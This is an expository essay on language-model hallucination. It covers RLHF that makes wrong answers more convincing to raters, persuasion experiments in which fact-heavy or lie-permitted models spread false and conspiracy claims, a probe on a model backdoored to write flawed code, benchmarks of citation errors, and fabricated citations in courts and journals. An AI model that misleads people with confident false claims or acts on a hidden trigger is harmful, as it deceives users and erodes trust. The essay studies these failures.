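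Raters approved more wrong answers from these models, but the models were trained in an unusual way, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. They better show what can happen when neither the model nor whatever scores its answers can check the facts. Something similar can happen in use. A publisher who asks when American copyright ends probably doesn't know, and so can't reward the right date. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled raters far less often.

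### Persuading with many facts

An answer can also seem well informed because it makes many specific claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues. They assigned the models different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims with a language model that could search the web. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

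The same instruction made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent of its claims, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. Under the settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate. The averages across all settings were 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent. Conversations under the most persuasive settings therefore contained about three times as many accurate claims as average and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

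The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without reliably changing persuasion. More likely, models make false claims because they run short of well-known facts when they have to supply so many, and guess the rest.

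Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where the models out-persuaded championship debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. Limiting the models to the debaters' length and speed cut their factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and removed their advantage over debaters who had practised against them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. It remains uncertain how much the claims themselves mattered, because there were few groups and the limit also changed the length and pace of the replies.

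Listeners were poor at detecting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with listeners' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that among people with little confidence in their own view, models were equally persuasive whether they argued for true or false claims. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead.

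Telling a model to concentrate on facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the instruction from the 2025 experiments with American participants and found no overall gain. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people who agreed with it from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while other models became slightly more persuasive. This casts doubt on a general rule that more information persuades more, but not on the finding that listeners rarely notice which claims are false. All these models were used to persuade people, so their error rates may not apply to ordinary answers.

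### Competence with language and indifference to truth

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) describes the gap between style and accuracy as a gap between two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional linguistic competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world. They argue that models are surprisingly good at formal competence but uneven at functional competence, and that the two rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on whether models understand language, recounts their example of people with aphasia, who may have limited command of language but can still solve logic puzzles and compose music.

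The distinction between formal and functional competence matters in the premise test. If a model is asked to suppose that Orwell died in 1960, formal competence alone lets it write "2020" or "2030" in an equally good sentence, but it needs functional competence to choose 2030. Functional competence is so broad, though, that all four faults in the copyright argument, from a missing fact to a guess, count as failures of it. The distinction therefore helps explain why the faulty versions read well, but it doesn't identify what went wrong in each.

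Critics also question the separation between language and thought. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that even if the two use different brain mechanisms in adults, they need not develop separately, and that language may influence many kinds of thinking. A language model also learns both abilities from the same text. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that if the two abilities also share mechanisms inside the network, separating them might require new designs or training methods.

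In a 2024 paper, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, and what he says may be true. According to the abstract reproduced by LLRX, the philosophers hold that models are, in an important way, indifferent to whether their output is true. They distinguish two senses of "bullshitter" and argue that models fit at least one, because a program can't be concerned with truth and its designers built it to produce text that merely looks like a statement of fact.

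On this view, a true answer can be as defective as a false one. The view fits the model that correctly guesses 2044 for the end of American copyright, because it would probably have guessed the same year under a different law. The view fits less well when a model passes the premise test. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento when researchers replaced Texas with California inside the network. If answers were chosen only for plausible wording, there would be no particular reason for the model to make the correct change.

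Defenders of the charge can reply that this shows models are sensitive to other information in the network, not to the world. The premise test indeed cannot establish where the premises came from. The charge therefore still applies to unsupported premises, but it poorly describes how models draw conclusions from premises they have been given.

### Signals of what a model knows

Models often have some internal indication of whether a statement is true, even when they don't use it, which is another argument against the charge that they are indifferent to the truth. When Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately about false claims it had just used to defend a wrong answer, it rejected 87 percent of them.

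Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that an instruction can make a model use such information. They asked GPT-4o to persuade people of conspiracy theories they were unsure about, and allowed it to lie. An automated check rated 22.8 percent of its checkable claims as false. When another group of participants talked to the same model with an added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share fell to 5.9 percent. The average number of checkable claims per conversation, including conversations that argued against a conspiracy, fell only from 12.6 to 12.0, so the model did not become more accurate by making far fewer claims.

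The weights were the same in both experiments, so the model must have had some way of selecting more accurate claims. It might have judged each claim, or the instruction might have moved it towards more careful writing, which tends to be more accurate in the training data. Either way, the selection depends on what the model learned in training, so an instruction to be truthful can't correct facts that are out of date. The topics were widely discussed, and a model may have much less information to draw on when it gives the title of an obscure dissertation.

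The conversations raised people's belief in the conspiracy by 4.6 points with the instruction and 11.9 points without it. Most of the theories were false, so the model could still mislead people somewhat with claims that were nearly all accurate. Checking the individual facts would not have revealed the problem, just as it would not have revealed the false "because" in the copyright argument.

Attempts to read such signals directly from a network have had mixed results. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. One probe distinguished correct from incorrect programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model after RLHF, and it did little better than chance.

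This is weak evidence that models lack a signal of their own errors. The earlier probe may have detected the trained response to the trigger rather than knowledge that the code was wrong. Wen and colleagues' models had often learned from incomplete prompts, so they may have lacked the information needed to recognize their errors, leaving nothing for a probe to detect. In the SALT benchmark, a model's confidence helped rank correct parts of a long answer above incorrect ones, though less well when the model reasoned first. Such a signal could improve truth-tracking only if it affected what the model wrote, for instance by making it abstain.

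### Where style and accuracy overlap

Some words affect both style and content. "Therefore" makes a paragraph read smoothly, but it also asserts that one claim follows from another, which may be false. "Probably" changes both the tone of a sentence and how much the writer is claiming. Lin and colleagues count words such as "However" as stylistic, although they can introduce a correction, so no count of this kind can completely separate style from accuracy. Researchers can still change one and measure the other, as Gudibande and colleagues did.

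Newer models have also improved in both style and accuracy, but the evidence is mixed on whether good style has become a better sign of accuracy. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, larger models with identical chat training were both more persuasive and more accurate. This pattern did not hold across versions of commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Some of the newer systems in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories for Costello and colleagues, so developers can also train a model to refuse such requests.

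Even when models that write better are also more accurate, the writing may not help a reader find the errors in a particular answer. If a model gets 95 percent of its claims right and states them all equally well, the prose doesn't show which 5 percent are false. Wording could help only if it varied with the model's confidence, as when the model writes "probably" before a date it recalls weakly. Training LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers had the opposite effect, giving 98 or 99 percent of LLaMA's answers the same authoritative tone.

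## What happens in real use

The share of unsupported claims a user should expect depends heavily on the question. On LongFact, whose topics are well documented on the web, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 models can be as low as about 1 percent, even without a web search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *HalluHard* to explain why they built a harder test, on which GPT-5's average failure rate was 72 percent.

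### Cited claims in law, medicine, research and programming

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and published research, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second language model generates the user's two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

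Outside programming, an automatic judge takes five claims from each answer, looks for the cited source and reads the relevant parts of its full text, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the source exists and supports what the model attributes to it. One failed claim described SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time, so checking only the title would have missed the error. In programming, the judge assesses the whole answer and fails it if it contains any invented package, import or function.

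The table gives failure rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| | Legal claims | Research claims | Medical claims | Programming answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

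Averaged over the four subjects, search cut Opus's rate from 60 to 30 percent and GPT-5.2's from 54 to 38 percent. These averages mix shares of claims with shares of whole answers. They also don't show the weaker legal results, where search helped Opus only moderately and GPT-5.2 not at all.

Search mainly reduced citations of works that don't exist. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 39 to 7 percent for Opus and from 28 to 6 percent for GPT-5.2. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 30 percent of Opus's claims and 52 percent of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because they choose different sources. Opus cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have found more specialised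 sources and described them without reading them.

A failed claim may be true but unsupported by its cited source. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims labelled by two postgraduate students, it agreed with them 97 percent of the time on whether the reference was right but only 88 percent on whether the source supported the claim. Even so, a failure rate near 30 percent is a serious problem for an argument. If failures were independent, all the claims in a five-claim argument would be supported only about one time in six.

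In law, medicine and research, the failure rate rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and found that 3 to 20 percent of the bad references in the first turn reappeared later. That is direct evidence that errors carry over, but most of the bad references did not reappear. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for more detail, which would raise the failure rate even if the first answer had no errors. The researchers did not plant or correct errors, so they can't separate the two causes. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the requests became narrower.

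More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but not Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions fell from 46 percent without reasoning to 26 percent at the highest effort, though it was higher at medium effort than at low. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44 and 47 percent at every setting.

The researchers also ran a smaller experiment to see when models abstain, using short questions about artworks and papers that were either real but obscure or invented. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented. This is probably because an obscure paper leaves enough traces in the training data for the model to recognise the title, but not enough for it to report what the paper found. The publisher's question about American copyright is of this kind, since a model that has seen the date once or twice is more likely to guess than one that has never encountered the book.

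### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses to measure guessing directly. The questions ask for short, exact facts in fields such as law, health, business and engineering. The model has no search or other tools, and it is prompted to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model marks each response correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

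The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong, which also depends on how many questions the model gets right. If a model answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 59 percent applies only to the other 40 percent, so the model gives a wrong answer to 0.59 × 0.40, or about 24 percent, of all the questions.

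Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the other rates. For illustration, the last column assumes 60 percent accuracy for every model.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions, at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24% |
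| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2% |

The rates vary widely even though all four models are recent. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate shows that a capable model can avoid guessing when it lacks a fact. Astra's high rate shows that a plain instruction to abstain when unsure is not enough to prevent guessing. However, a model that declines often may also withhold answers it would have got right, and the rate alone doesn't measure this. Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

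Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess because tests give no credit for abstaining, but this test does. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's overall index gives a weight of 10 percent to accuracy on these questions and 5 percent to one minus the hallucination rate. Under those weights, a model with 60 percent accuracy and a 59 percent hallucination rate gains from an extra answer only if that answer has at least an 83 percent chance of being right. A developer who cared only about this part of the index would therefore train such a model to guess less. But it is a small part of one index, and most other tests still reward a lucky guess.

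In 2025, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39 percent of the original questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 81 percent, so it was wrong on about half of all the questions. Astra's rate is much lower, but the two are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the question set in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or were publicly available, added new ones and corrected faulty ones.

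### Which findings have expired

Much of the evidence on hallucination comes from models that few people still use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly such evidence goes out of date. They repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend for how each effect changed with release date. They counted a finding as expired if its trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026.

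By that standard, 44 percent of the findings had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent had persisted, and 6 percent had grown stronger.

The finding that language models often fabricate citations is out of date. In 2023, 55 percent of the works that ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. The finding that models have trouble locating facts in the middle of long contexts is also out of date, which suggests that the position effects measured on smaller models with 18-document prompts would be weaker in current systems.

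Failures on two-hop questions had lessened but not disappeared, in line with the rising scores on questions about real facts. The same was true of hallucination in niche subjects, invented software packages and the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer a question that starts from B. These remaining faults arise when the model must combine facts, use a fact in a direction it has not practised or recall something rare, which is close to the causes that the training experiments identified.

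The percentages describe famous findings, which may stop holding sooner than others. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson told Axios, in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), that AI companies concentrate on "producing models that respond to observed problems". Miscounting letters was a well-known problem, so developers had good reason to fix it. An error that nobody has written about may last longer. Originally reported effects also tend to be overestimates, because researchers publish and cite striking results more than dull ones, so some of the apparent decline may not come from better models.

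Academic publishing adds its own delay. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) points to an April 2026 study that found doctoral students better than generative AI at some written questions. The study tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Invented citations in court and in print

Invented citations are becoming more common in courts and journals, even though leading models now rarely produce them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

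The article is not a strong source. It gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, close to the 4 percent that Artificial Analysis reported for Argon and well below the 11 percent it reported for Carbon, so the two models may have been confused. The court totals also seem to be cumulative, which means they can only rise. The roughly 1,400 cases added in the latest year are a better measure of the trend.

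In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues made a more careful count, this one of fabricated references in computing-education papers. They started with 113,588 references from 5,225 publications dated between 2021 and April 2026. They automatically matched these against publication databases, which left 464 suspicious references, and then searched for each of those by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained demonstrably false details.

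Thirty references met that standard, in 14 papers. Thirteen seemed to be entirely made up. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. For example, one paper cited "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" with the right conference but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. A citation is a small set of facts that have to belong together, and in these 17 the writer, or the writer's software, got only some of them right.

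At the field's Technical Symposium, the count rose from 3 references in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The number of affected papers is a better guide, because someone who pastes in one unchecked citation often pastes in several. That number rose from three to seven, or 2.3 percent of the 2026 papers. This increase is weak evidence by itself, because if both years were equally prone to the problem, at least seven of the ten affected papers would fall in the later year by chance about one time in six. But Denny and colleagues cite a similar study of conferences on language technology, which found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise too large to be chance.

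These counts probably miss many cases. Of the 73,968 references that the software could not match to a publication in its main database, the researchers examined only those that appeared to cite a computing-education venue, so they would have missed a made-up article in a psychology journal. They also looked only at published papers, so they could not count fabrications that reviewers had already caught.

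Counts of nonexistent works also leave out the more common error in HalluHard, which is citing a real source that does not support the claim. With search on, bad references affected 6 or 7 percent of research claims, and unsupported content affected four to eight times as many. If the same holds for briefs and papers, the fabricated citations on record are a small part of all citation errors.

### Why the counts can rise while models improve

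ChatGPT invented more than half of its citations in 2023, yet Denny and colleagues found no verified fabrications in papers from 2021 to 2024. All 30 that they found were in papers from 2025 and 2026, when models had become much better at citing. The number of fabrications in print therefore does not follow the error rate of the best models.

The number of invented citations in circulation is the product of four quantities: how many documents people write with AI, how many citations each contains, how often the model invents one, and how often an invented one gets past the author and everyone else. Suppose that in one year people write 10,000 documents with AI, each with 20 citations. The model invents 5 percent of the citations, and people catch 90 percent of those, which leaves 1,000 in circulation. A few years later, the model invents only 1 percent, but people write 100,000 such documents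 and catch only 80 percent of the invented citations because they trust the model more. That leaves 4,000 in circulation, even though each citation is one fifth as likely to be invented.

Users may well trust a model more as its errors become rarer. A lawyer who finds that half of a chatbot's cases don't exist will look up every one, but if the first fifty all turn out to be real, looking up the next will feel like a waste of time.

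The number of recorded cases also depends on how many people check. A fabrication enters a tracker only if an opponent or a judge notices it and somebody reports it, and more people have been checking since a few well-known sanctions. Lawyers who find the mistake before filing leave no record. Nobody knows how many briefs were drafted with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 1,598 cases. The cases are evidence of harm and careless checking, but they are a poor basis for comparing models.

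The records contain even less information about which fault occurred. An invented case might come from a model that never learned the real one, a model that stored it but could not recall it, or an old free chatbot without access to search. Dickson (2026) notes in *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* that developers usually assume the model never learned the fact, though Calderon and colleagues found that strong models had stored nearly all of the facts tested. A garbled author list could also be a person's own mistake. Denny and colleagues can argue that most of the garbled lists they found were not, because they found nothing comparable in papers from before 2025, but they don't know which tool any of the authors used.

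### Long proofs and cheap checks

Mathematics seems to contradict this. A research proof may have hundreds of steps that depend on each other, and one wrong sign can ruin it. Yet on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

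Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so failed attempts do no harm. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent try, it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, and the checker will identify the proof that works. Three hundred legal opinions on the same question would be much less useful, because no program can determine which of them is right. The checker can also show where a proof fails so that the model can repair that step, which keeps errors from compounding over a long chain.

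The manuscripts are also a selected sample. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover fewer than one in ten. A mathematician can set a failed attempt aside with little harm, but a lawyer whose client asks about copyright has to answer that particular question and can't present only the successes.

But formal checking can't be the whole explanation, since more than half of the manuscripts came without proof code. OpenAI may have checked those in other ways. Developers can also train models on problems with checkable answers. A persuasive mistake is less likely to be rewarded there than when the rater is a person who doesn't know the answer. A model trained this way might make fewer errors even when no checker is running.

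Programming is a useful middle case because code, unlike a medical guideline, can be checked by running it. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 invented something in 26 percent of its programming answers in HalluHard, while 84 to 86 percent of its individual research and medical claims failed. These results fit the idea that checkable subjects produce more reliable models, but Fan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that function names appear often on the web, while the details of a paper may appear only in the paper itself.

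Another difference between proofs and arguments from facts is that the problem itself supplies most of what a proof needs. A model that forgets a lemma can often prove it again, but it can't derive a fact like the date of Orwell's death.

Suppose somebody wrote the copyright argument in the proof checker Lean, with the dates and legal rules as premises. Lean would reject the version that gives 2019 for the end of British copyright, because 1950 plus 70 is 2020. It would also reject the version that clears the New York edition without mentioning American law, because the premises don't support that conclusion. It would accept the versions in which Orwell dies in 1960 or the American date is a guessed 2039, because both arguments are valid even though each has a false premise. A perfect proof checker would therefore catch a failure to combine facts or a missing fact that leaves a gap in the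 argument, but not a false premise, even one the model guessed to fill such a gap.

Someone has to consult a source to check the premises, and the time this takes varies enormously. Looking up whether a court case exists takes a minute or two, so an invented case is about the easiest error in law to prevent. Lawyers filed hundreds of them anyway, so a quick check helps only if somebody does it before the document goes out. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes much longer. The two students who labelled about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first.
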